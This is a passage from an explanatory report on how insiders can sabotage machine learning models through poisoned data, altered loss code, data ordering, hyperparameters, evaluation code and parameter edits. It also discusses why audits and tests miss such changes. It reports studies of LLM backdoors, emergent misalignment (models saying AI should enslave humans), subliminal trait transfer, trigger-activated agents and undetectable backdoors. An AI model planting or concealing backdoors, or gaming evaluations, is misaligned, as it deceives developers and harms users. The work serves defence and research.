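Deletion takes slightly more work (at least 889 frauds, compared with just over 800), but it leaves no false labels to find. Data teams often delete records because they are duplicated or damaged, or because a customer has asked. Someone would have to compare the training data with the original payment records to discover the gap. The insider also has to keep the merchant's legitimate payments. If she deleted everything, the model's predictions for the merchant would depend on similar merchants, whose late-night payments may still be labelled "fraud".

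### Examples that plant a backdoor

The drawback of a blind spot for the insider is that other criminals can find it and add to the merchant's losses. A backdoor avoids this. The insider adds payments that look fraudulent but contain a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase in the payment reference, and labels them legitimate. Similar payments without the phrase are still labelled "fraud", so the model can fit both groups only by learning to treat the phrase as strong evidence that a payment is legitimate. Ordinary payments never contain the phrase, so the model's accuracy on the test set stays the same.

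In images, the trigger can be a pattern too faint to see, and in text it can be a word, a sentence or a writing style. If it is a writing style, people who already write that way would set off the backdoor without knowing it existed. An insider could use such a trigger against a particular social group without needing an accomplice to present it.

### The 250-document study

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, it learns to answer requests by training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, which for a large model would mean an implausibly large number of documents.

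In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a short trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and ran each configuration three times, training 72 models in all.

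They measured the result by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already means visibly worse text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a reliable backdoor at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. "Near-constant" is a fair description, although the results for different model sizes match more closely with 500 documents. With 250, the curves in Anthropic's own account end at about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the others.

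The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a fine-tuning set of *n* examples of which *b* were poisoned, they fitted this formula to the share *A* of triggered requests that the model obeyed:

*A* = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

By this formula, an insider needs about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 to reach 80% obedience, and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same results, so the exact figures matter less than how little *n* affects them.

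The limits they state are serious. In pretraining, they tested models of up to only 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor can produce. Anthropic notes that earlier studies found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write unsafe code or bypass its safety rules. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which examines how a hidden backdoor might lead an AI agent to leak data, says the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could plant anything so complex in a leading model.

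Further training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues taught one of their models to switch from English to German at a trigger, then fine-tuned it to answer in English, and the backdoor almost vanished. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, about 100 corrective examples cut the rate of switching to below 30%. But these examples targeted the unwanted behaviour directly, and a company that doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write them. Earlier work on larger models also found backdoors that survived safety training, so it remains unclear whether further training reliably removes them.

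Needing only 250 poisoned documents makes poisoning easier for outsiders than expected. Insiders could have added 50,000 anyway, so the low number helps them mainly by making the poison much harder to find by reading. If the 13-billion-parameter model's training text averaged 1,000 tokens per document, it would contain 260 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

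### Preference ratings and later stages

After fine-tuning, many developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these ratings to give each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose honest raters prefer candid answers about one company's product 80% of the time. The reward model learns to score candid answers higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If an insider reverses 30 of every 100 ratings, all taken from the 80 that favoured candour, the gap shrinks to zero and training no longer rewards candour. The insider has to reverse a large share of the ratings on that subject, but a narrow subject may have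 only a few hundred.

A false rating is also easier to defend than a false fraud label. Whether a payment was fraudulent is a matter of fact, and a customer will eventually complain, but a rater who picks the evasive answer can say that she found it more polite. Souly and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers planted backdoors through preference ratings, so false ratings can teach a model hidden triggers as well as bias it.

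*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines the poisoning of more than one of these later stages. In a pipeline where the language model learned directly from the preference ratings, without a separate reward model, the effects of poisoning the fine-tuning data and the ratings added up. The same number of poisoned examples worked better split between the two stages than concentrated in either. In a pipeline with a separate reward model, poisoning either stage alone had no significant effect, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor.

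The second result is a problem for companies that check their data stage by stage. One team could train a model on the suspect fine-tuning data, another could train one on the ratings, and both could correctly find nothing wrong with their own stage. The result also means that someone who can write to both datasets is more dangerous than their access to either one would suggest.

### What an outside poisoner has to guess

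Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the attacker most researchers study, an outsider who posts material on websites or contributes to a crowdsourced dataset. Moderators may delete his material, and the collector may limit how much it takes from any one source, so the attack gets harder the more examples he needs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that training takes place in a trusted environment, which excludes most of what an insider could do.

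Anthropic argues that an outsider's main problem was getting documents into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could simply make the page longer. A data engineer can guarantee inclusion by reading the filter's rules and testing her examples against them in private, or by adding the examples after the filter has run. d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba (2023), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, observed that organisations had adopted few technical methods to stop a malicious insider from poisoning a dataset that others had already curated, and mostly relied on policies about who should have access.

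An insider may also control the data mixture. If training draws on a small, trusted source five times as often as on the open web, each example hidden in that source gets five times the exposure. The insider can also choose when the model trains on the poison. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, spreading the poison evenly through the data worked best. Clean training after the poison wore the backdoor away. Putting the poison at the end worked with 100 or more poisoned examples and a constant learning rate, but failed when the learning rate shrank during training, because the model was hardly changing by then. An insider may be able to arrange the order of the data and look up the learning rate, which an outsider can't do.

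### Flawed code and broad misbehaviour

In the examples so far, the harm has resembled the poisoned data. False fraud labels taught the model to miss fraud, and gibberish taught it to write gibberish. A reviewer who knew which harm to worry about would therefore know what to look for in the data. But training data can also cause harm in areas far from its subject. The researchers who first reported this effect, in February 2025, named it emergent misalignment.

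Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model rated 20% of its answers misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that an unhappy wife hire a killer. With the newer GPT-4.1 the figure rose to about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

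Three comparison models did not develop the same broad misbehaviour. One learned from secure code, and another from examples of obeying harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for flawed code, for example to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. If that is right, a reviewer can't judge an answer without reading its request, and an insider could turn the third dataset into the harmful one by deleting a sentence from each request.

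A reviewer who searched the 6,000 answers for hatred or violence would find none, but a programmer who checked the code would find a security flaw in every answer. The resulting model's misbehavior would almost certainly be noticed on the first day of testing, since it gives bad answers to one in five everyday questions. However, Betley and colleagues also trained versions that misbehaved only when a chosen trigger appeared in the request, and ordinary questions would not expose those.

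Other groups have produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. But Betley and colleagues also cite work in which broad misbehaviour appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and in which a little further training on harmless examples greatly reduced it. Few outsiders could supply that much of a company's fine-tuning data, but an insider who sets the mixture could, although it would be hard to hide from anyone who opened the file. The researchers caution that answers to eight questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

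### Numbers that carry a preference

Training data can change a model's behaviour even when the right expert, inspecting the data, would find nothing. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told the teacher, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers 30,000 times. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, kept 10,000 of the rest, and fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers call this effect subliminal learning.

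Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers used a GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and removed 34 numbers with dark associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. In a more realistic test, the same teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The researchers filtered out every wrong answer and anything that looked even slightly suspect, 56% of the total, but a student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

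Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why. Both models start from the same parameters, and the teacher's own training shifts them by a small step Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student corrects its squared error against the teacher, it moves by a multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this move and the teacher's is a multiple of

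Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

which is never negative. So whatever the input, imitating the teacher moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. The argument covers one small step, however, and doesn't say how large the effect will be after full training.

Inspecting the data does not reliably reveal this kind of tampering. Cloud and colleagues tried reading the most common outputs by hand, asking a language model to look for hints of the trait, and putting the examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the preference, but none of these methods worked reliably. A reviewer would have to ask which model generated the data and how its makers had trained it. An insider who ran the teacher model could lie about this unless there was a more reliable record of where the data came from, such as a signed dataset.

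The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same initial parameters, as the theorem assumes. It did not appear when they came from different base models, except with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently share theirs.

The effect proved even more fragile when Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, mainly with animal preferences, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small add-on, or adapter, and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, a model called Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training with its default system prompt, it mentioned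 them in up to 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in at most 13.1% when tested without one.

Calling subliminal learning an artifact of adapters may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues also produced it in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, a result that is hard to attribute to language-model adapters. And because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, outsiders can't tell whether the results with GPT models depended on adapters. Nief and colleagues do show that a poisoner would need to know the base model, the adapter's size and the prompt that users will see. A stranger would have serious difficulty learning these details, but an engineer on the project would know all three.

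### Data checks against someone who knows them

Anthropic describes poisoning as somewhat favourable to the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. But an insider can learn what the inspection covers before she chooses the poison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that several earlier defences were defeated by attacks designed around them. Their own method looks for training settings under which a model needs more poison to learn a backdoor, and it raised the amount needed by a factor of three to five with little loss of accuracy. This helps against an outsider who has to work to add each poisoned example, but a data engineer can copy hers as often as she likes.

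Filtering can even help her. One common-sense filter removes any example whose label differs from the labels of most similar examples. After the insider has relabelled 850 of the merchant's frauds, the late-night payments consist of 1,850 marked "legitimate" and 150 marked "fraud". The filter would remove the 150, which are the only correct fraud labels left. Such filters assume that poisoned examples are in the minority, which may be true of the whole dataset but false in the subset that the insider has chosen.

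Duplicate labelling, in which two people label each payment independently, protects well against corrupt labellers. Suppose a bank randomly assigns every suspected fraud among 50 labellers. A single corrupt labeller would see about 40 of the merchant's 1,000 frauds, far short of the 800 she needs, so random assignment stops her even before anyone checks her work. If two of the 50 conspired, they would both be assigned a given payment only once in 1,225 times. But a data engineer can still alter the labels after they leave the labelling tool, and whoever writes the labelling instructions can mislead both labellers. Duplicate labelling is also weaker for preference ratings, because honest raters often disagree.

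Influence estimates approximate how much a model's score for a given input, such as a fraud it missed, would change if a training example were removed. In the bank's case, removing one false label would raise the missed fraud's score by only 0.00006, so no single example would stand out. Removing all 850 would raise it from 0.87 to 0.92 and put these payments back on hold. The method can therefore help an investigator who already suspects a group of examples, such as everything one account edited in March. It doesn't help much before a customer complains, and if the insider deleted frauds instead of relabelling them, the training data contains no altered examples to find.

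The most useful check is probably a set of payments with independently verified labels that the people who build the model can't edit. Several of the defences in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* also depend on a small clean dataset, so an insider who could write to it would defeat all of them. Even if nobody has tampered with the set, the bank would again need a separate count for each merchant. Among 1,000 verified frauds, about 10 would come from the targeted merchant, too few for the overall catch rate to show that the model had missed them all. The bank should also keep the contents secret and add newly confirmed frauds regularly, or the insider can choose a pattern that the set doesn't contain. The check would still miss a backdoor, since no verified payment would carry the trigger, so the bank would have to look for the backdoor in the finished model.

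## How can a change to training code or hyperparameters corrupt a model?

An insider can corrupt a model trained on clean data by changing the training code or hyperparameters, which determine what parameters the model learns from that data. Reviewing the dataset won't reveal the change.

### One step of training

Every small adjustment during training follows the same formula:

new θ = old θ − η × *g*

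Here θ stands for the parameters and η for the learning rate. The loss measures how far the model's scores for a batch of examples are from the labels. The gradient *g* gives how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, so subtracting it moves the parameters towards a smaller loss.

An insider can interfere with every part of the training process. Editing the loss code changes the goal of training. The data mixture and the order of the examples determine which batch produces each gradient. The program derives its random choices, including the starting parameters and the shuffling, from a number called the seed. The stopping rule ends training, usually after a fixed number of steps or when the results stop improving.

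One extra zero in the learning rate can stop a model from fully learning rare patterns while it still learns common ones. Suppose the fraud model has two patterns to learn, one of which is a hundred times rarer and so contributes a hundredth as much to the gradient. In the simplest textbook case, with learning rate η, each step removes a fraction η of the remaining error on the common pattern and η/100 of the error on the rare one. After 10,000 steps with η = 0.1, the model has learned both, and the rare pattern's error has shrunk to 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, of its original size. If somebody types 0.01 instead, the common pattern's error still vanishes, but 0.9999^10,000, or 37%, of the rare pattern's error remains. Stopping after 1,000 steps at the original rate leaves the same 37%. Overall accuracy would hardly change in either case, because so few payments follow the rare pattern.

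### A typing error or sabotage?

The bank's researcher made a missed fraud count 81 times as much as a false alarm, so the bank held every kind of payment in which at least 10% of payments were fraudulent. For a general weight *w*, that limit is 9/(*w* + 9). If the settings file contains 18 instead of 81, the limit rises to 33%.

Suppose 300 of the 2,000 payments the bank holds each day lie between the two limits, and 60 of the 300 are fraudulent. The new model releases all 300. The bank now catches 74% of the fraud instead of 80%, but its reviewers have 15% fewer payments to check, and the share that is fraudulent rises from 40% to 44%. The researcher can say she swapped two digits, or that she chose 18 to spare honest customers a delay. Both explanations are plausible, and the settings file can't show whether either is true. An investigator would have to look elsewhere for a motive, as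 prosecutors did in Wang's messages.

A researcher on the project has permission to change the loss weight, and colleagues expect her to experiment with it, so a malicious change may go unnoticed. Duddu and colleagues excluded hyperparameters from their analysis of colluding attackers because they thought an attacker could not meaningfully manipulate them without detection. But they were considering hyperparameters such as model size, which anyone can check against the specification, and outside attackers who supply data or models.

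Choosing among seeds can hide tampering even better, since no seed is wrong. If honest runs vary as much as they did on Duddu and colleagues' harder set of images, a researcher who trains 20 models and keeps the best can expect a score about 0.9 points above the average through luck alone, enough to hide a small amount of deliberate damage. Honest researchers also pick the best of several runs. A team can prevent this kind of concealment by fixing the seeds in advance and reporting every run.

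### A second goal in the loss code

Three years before they published *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, planted backdoors by changing only the code that computes the loss. Their version computed the ordinary loss for each batch. It then made copies of some examples, added the trigger, gave the copies the attacker's chosen label, and computed a second loss on them. Training minimised a weighted sum of the two:

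loss = α₀ × (ordinary loss) + α₁ × (backdoor loss)

The altered copies existed only in the computer's memory, so nobody could have found them by inspecting the dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov called the attack blind because they assumed an attacker who contributes code to a project but never sees its data, training runs or finished model. Such an attacker can't tell in advance which weights α will let the model learn both tasks, so the code recalculated them during training. An insider who can watch the run would not have this problem.

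| Main task | Trigger and effect | Accuracy on the main task, clean and backdoored | Success of the backdoor task, clean and backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in photographs (1.28 million training images) | A pattern of nine pixels makes the model answer "hen" | 65.3% and 65.3% | 0% and 99% |
| Judge whether film reviews are positive (10,000 training reviews) | The name "Ed Wood" makes any review positive | 91.4% and 91.3% | 53% and 98% |
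| Count the faces in a photograph (22,424 training images) | One altered pixel makes the model identify four chosen people | 87.3% and 86.9% | 4% and 62% |

The second backdoor, like one triggered by a writing style, needs no accomplice. The third is the most worrying because it turns a harmless counting system into a tool for recognising individuals. In all three cases, ordinary accuracy changes too little to raise suspicion.

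Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a careful reader of the code could have found the change. But they found that the automatic tests in the three most popular code collections built on PyTorch checked only the shape of the loss (whether it was a single number or a list, for example), not its value. The extra calculations also take time and memory, but a team would notice this only if it knew how much a normal run uses.

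Two months later, *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), a survey, listed altered code as a separate way to plant a backdoor, alongside poisoned data and a compromised training environment. Other researchers have since built better tests for training code, mostly to catch accidental errors. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool that compares the intermediate results of a training run spread over many processors with those of a trusted version on a single processor. The tool found 14 errors, three of them new, in Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for training large models. None of the 14 had caused an error message. The same comparison should expose many deliberate changes to the framework, as long as the insider can't also edit the trusted version.

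### The same data in a different order

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, left both the data and the loss alone and changed only the order in which the model received its examples. Two training steps are enough to explain why order matters. After the model has trained on batch 1 and then on batch 2, its parameters are approximately

θ − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂) + η²*H*₂*g*₁

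where *H*₂ describes how the gradient of batch 2 changes as the parameters move. The middle term is the same in either order, but the last becomes η²*H*₁*g*₂ if batch 2 comes first. The difference is tiny for one pair of batches. Over thousands of steps in random order, such differences have no consistent direction, while an attacker can choose an order in which they add up.

The attacker ranked examples by how badly a small stand-in model predicted them, then arranged them by rank, for instance from easy to hard. After 100 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a normally trained model classified 90.5% of the test images correctly. When the attacker rearranged whole batches, accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker also regrouped the examples so that each batch contained images of similar difficulty, the model did little better than guessing.

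Rearranging whole batches raised accuracy on the training images from 95.5% to more than 99%, because the model was memorising them. A researcher who watched only training accuracy would have thought training was going unusually well.

A brief attack can have lasting effects. Shumailov and colleagues manipulated the order of the training data in only the tenth pass and left the other 99 in random order. One ordering left the model 3 points worse at the end of training. The most damaging ordering, in which every batch contained a single class, set training back for more than 90 passes. They also planted backdoors by choosing genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of images with a trigger. The best version worked on 91% of triggered images on average, with a standard deviation of 13 points, compared with more than 99% for poisoned data. Another trigger, made of white lines, worked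 at most 34% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance.

The attack has limits. Rearranging whole batches had no real effect on a model that sorted news articles by topic. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points if batches were newly drawn in each pass, although regrouping the examples still did severe damage. Developers usually train large language models on most of their text only once or a few times, so an outsider who spends the first pass studying the data would have little time left to use what he learned, but an insider could study the data beforehand. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's strength depends on when the poisoned data appears in training, which is a milder example of the same sensitivity to order.

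A platform administrator at the bank could carry out this attack without permission to edit the data or the training code. Shumailov and colleagues write that the order of the training examples could be changed in the operating system, the disk or the storage manager, among other places. ByteDance's team allegedly found edits in a similar place, the component that feeds examples to the model. Few projects check whether the order was random, and Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers should be able to show where the randomness came from.

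### Crashes, delays and quiet changes

Some sabotage makes a run fail outright. If the learning rate in the two-pattern example were 2.1, each step would multiply the size of the common pattern's error by 1.1, making it almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. The team would know within minutes that something was wrong. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) similarly divides ordinary errors into crashes, which usually leave an error message, and silent bugs, which produce wrong results without one.

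Sabotage can also slow a training run without stopping it, which wastes time and money. A learning rate set slightly too low, or a single pass through the data in a bad order, may add days to a long run, and the team will probably conclude that the problem was harder than expected. A rival company or foreign government may want only to cause delay.

A change is hard to notice when it weakens one property but leaves the headline results intact or improves them. For example, some developers add random noise to each gradient so that the model can't memorise individual people's records, a technique called differentially private training. The noise lowers accuracy, so if an insider secretly reduces the noise, the model scores better on ordinary tests while customers lose the protection the company promised. Safety training has a similar weakness. If someone halves the share of examples that teach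 a language model to refuse dangerous requests, users may find the model more helpful, and only a test with dangerous requests would reveal the difference.

Tampering like this is hard to recognise because accidental silent errors are also common. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking a model before training, examined 18 silent training errors from an earlier collection. The tool could not detect fifteen of them because they lay in the code around the model or in the software beneath it. One involved the seeds used to load data, which an insider might also change to tamper with the order of examples.

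### Tampering with the test

A damaged model still has to pass its evaluation, so an insider has reason to tamper with the evaluation code too. On a test set with 1,000 frauds, the bank's model trained with the typo would catch 740, or 74%. If the code silently skips 75 of the frauds that the model missed, the report shows 740 out of 925, or 80%, the same rate as before the typo. An insider could also count a fraud as caught when its score is well below the bank's real threshold, or copy test payments into the training data so that the model is trained on the answers. Honest researchers also leak test data by accident, so the insider could claim that the copying was a mistake.

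*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, tested two ways to check reported results. A program that traced every number in a report back to its source flagged all 49 reports in which the report, the results file and the run log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same false result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, and 21 of its objections identified the real fault. Altered scoring code writes the same wrong number to the report, the results file and the log, so an organisation that only checks its reports against its logs would miss it. Scoring the model again with separately written code would help more than checking reports against logs.

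### How often reviewers find the changes

Reviewers catch ordinary software bugs fairly well. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the top five findings from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 covered 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before a change was merged and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards.

Machine learning code with many bugs is hard to repair fully. In *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent planted bugs in 22 machine learning projects and 14 AI models tried to fix them. With one bug per project, the best model fully repaired 95% of the projects, but with 23 to 60 bugs the best repaired only 9%. The models knew the code was broken, but someone reviewing a routine change would not. With ten bugs per project, Claude Opus 5.5 restored the test score to 92% of its original level on average but fully repaired only 14% of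 the projects. A team that stops fixing a damaged model once its score recovers may therefore leave some of the sabotage in place.

The most realistic bugs were also the hardest to fix. Many were poor but defensible modelling choices, such as discarding too many ordinary examples, rather than errors someone could spot by reading the code. The bank's value of 18 instead of 81 would belong in this group.

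A written specification should make review easier, but only if somebody notices where the code departs from it. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 635 mismatches between scientific papers and their code, 92 real and 543 planted, and tested 22 models on them. The two best models each found 46.7% of the real mismatches. About a quarter of the real mismatches concerned the loss, the part of the code that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered.

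Reviewers who flag more code catch more faults but also wrongly flag more correct code. In Dong's evaluation on scientific programs, an AI auditor that read each program eight times flagged 72.8% of 81 faulty programs and 36.0% of 150 correct ones. The faults were mistakes by the AI that wrote the programs, and the tests that determined which programs were faulty contain errors, so these figures are at best a rough guide to how well such an auditor would detect sabotage.

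*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a real case of insider sabotage. An expert carried out ten AI safety projects honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions with false conclusions, using flaws in the design, the code or the report. Twenty-five auditors completed 104 audits of these 22 versions. For each audit, they received the code, the results and a log of file changes and commands. They had 90 minutes of working time and could use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

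The auditors did little better than chance. Given a random sabotaged project and a random honest one, they were more suspicious of the sabotaged one 59% of the time (margin of error 37% to 77%), where guessing would give 50%. They fully identified a planted flaw in 27 of 155 opportunities, or 17%, and nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 flaws. One of the lesser flaws was fine-tuning a model on 10,000 examples instead of the 20,000 in the honest version, which looks like an ordinary way to save resources. Finding one flaw didn't lead auditors to the rest. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified the same serious flaw, but none of them found the other two.

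AI auditors probably did somewhat better than the human auditors, even though they could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws and GPT-6 Astra 26%, but with only ten projects, their advantage could be chance. The human and AI auditors found partly different flaws, but their combined reports left 13 flaws not fully identified, including five of the 17 serious ones.

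Some features of the experiment favoured the saboteur, who knew the honest result before starting. Researchers who tried to predict such results were fully correct only about 40% of the time. One person designed all the sabotage, so other saboteurs might be easier to catch. Shenoy and colleagues think auditors with more experience of safety research might do significantly better. They also cite ResearchArena, another 2026 experiment, in which monitors caught more sabotage when they could run the resulting programs, though they still missed some.

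The auditors also knew that half of the versions they might receive were sabotaged, an advantage a company would lack. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only one project in a hundred were sabotaged and the auditors performed just as well, about 1.6% of the projects they flagged would be sabotaged. A company would have to investigate about 60 honest projects for every sabotaged one it found.

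## What can be hidden in model parameters, and can testing find it?

An insider with write access to a finished model can tamper with it by changing its parameters or the file that stores them, without touching the data or the training code.

### Four ways to change a finished model

The crudest way to tamper with a model's parameters is to replace the whole file. An insider could substitute a model trained elsewhere, as Tian's colleagues allege he did with PixArt, or an older version of the bank's own model from before it was trained to detect a new kind of fraud. An auditor who examined only the old version would find nothing malicious in it. A digital signature on the approved file lets the server detect the swap automatically.

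She can also train the model a little further on examples of her choice. This can have the same effects as data poisoning, but the bad examples never enter the official training data, where a colleague might find them.

Editing selected parameters by hand needs no examples at all. Suppose the last step of the fraud model adds up the evidence into a total *z* and converts it into a score:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

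The late-night payments to the targeted merchant score 81/82, or 0.988 (rounded to 0.99 in the earlier table), which means odds of 81 to 1 and a *z* of 4.39. The threshold of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 and a *z* of 2.20. If one parameter is added to *z* whenever a payment goes to this merchant, lowering it by 2.2 brings *z* down to 2.19, and all these payments fall just below the threshold. In a large network, many parameters share the influence of one merchant, so an insider would have trouble working out which to change, but she could train the network further to adjust them automatically.

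Finally, she can attach a LoRA adapter in a separate file, so a comparison that covers only the original model's file misses the change. Adapters can carry elaborate changes. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used one adapter to plant a hidden behaviour in Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and a second to train the model not to reveal it. It then merged the two adapters by adding their parameters together.

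A model file can also contain ordinary malware that runs when a server loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from tampering with the parameters, because malware scanners look for malicious code and a backdoor in the parameters is only a pattern in a large table of numbers.

### Settings that leave the parameters intact

A running model's output also depends on its serving settings, including the system prompt, the adapter that the server loads, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the program that turns a raw payment into features. If that program starts filling in the wrong merchant code, an undamaged fraud model will give wrong scores. An evaluator who tests the model file with the correct program will pass it, because the file itself is sound. She has to test the whole system with the settings that customers will get, and somebody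 has to check for later changes to those settings, like the change to Grok's prompt.

Settings are usually easier to inspect than parameters, because people can read them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) treats the system prompt as part of the input, so any auditor with full access can see a secret in the prompt.

A harmless-looking setting can activate a backdoor hidden in a model's parameters. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes AI agents whose system prompt records the user's name, location and internet address. The researchers trained the agents to carry out a planted task when, for example, the location was Reykjavik. A reviewer who read that prompt would see an ordinary city. An insider who could edit the location field could activate the backdoor for any customer, without the customer typing a trigger.

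### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose an insider has planted a backdoor in the fraud model that releases any payment with a certain phrase in its reference, and that the phrase turns up by chance in one payment in 100,000. The evaluator tests the model on a full day's 1,000,000 payments. About ten contain the phrase, but nearly all of those are legitimate, and the model is right to release them. Only a fraudulent payment with the phrase can reveal the backdoor. If a share *q* of frauds contain the phrase, the chance that a test with *n* frauds includes none of them is

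(1 − *q*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*qn*)

With *q* = 0.00001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance that the test includes no such fraud is 99%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the evaluator would need about 300,000 frauds, or 300 days' worth. Even then, it would be hard to notice among the roughly 60,000 frauds that the model misses anyway.

A careful insider would choose a trigger that customers are unlikely to write by chance, such as a code of eight letters and digits. There are 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, such codes, and an evaluator who tried a million a day would need about 7,700 years to try them all. She would do better to examine the parameters for clues to the trigger, though they may not contain any that she can find.

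### Backdoors that provably resist testing

Some backdoors leave no clues that any practical method could find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells applicants how to alter the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan. A bank employee could sell the same service.

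Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one, Train, produces a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest one, Backdoor, produces a classifier *h*′ and a secret key *k*. A program called Activate takes any input *x* and the key, and returns a slightly different input *x*′ for which

*h*′(*x*′) = −*h*′(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell models made by Backdoor from models made by Train noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it escapes testers who can only submit inputs and see answers, and white-box undetectable if it also escapes testers who have the model's full design and all its parameters.

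The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The insider builds a signature check into the model alongside the original classifier. The combined model treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as a few insignificant digits, as a possible signature. For practically every ordinary input the signature is invalid, and the model returns the original classifier's output. If the signature is valid, the model changes that output.

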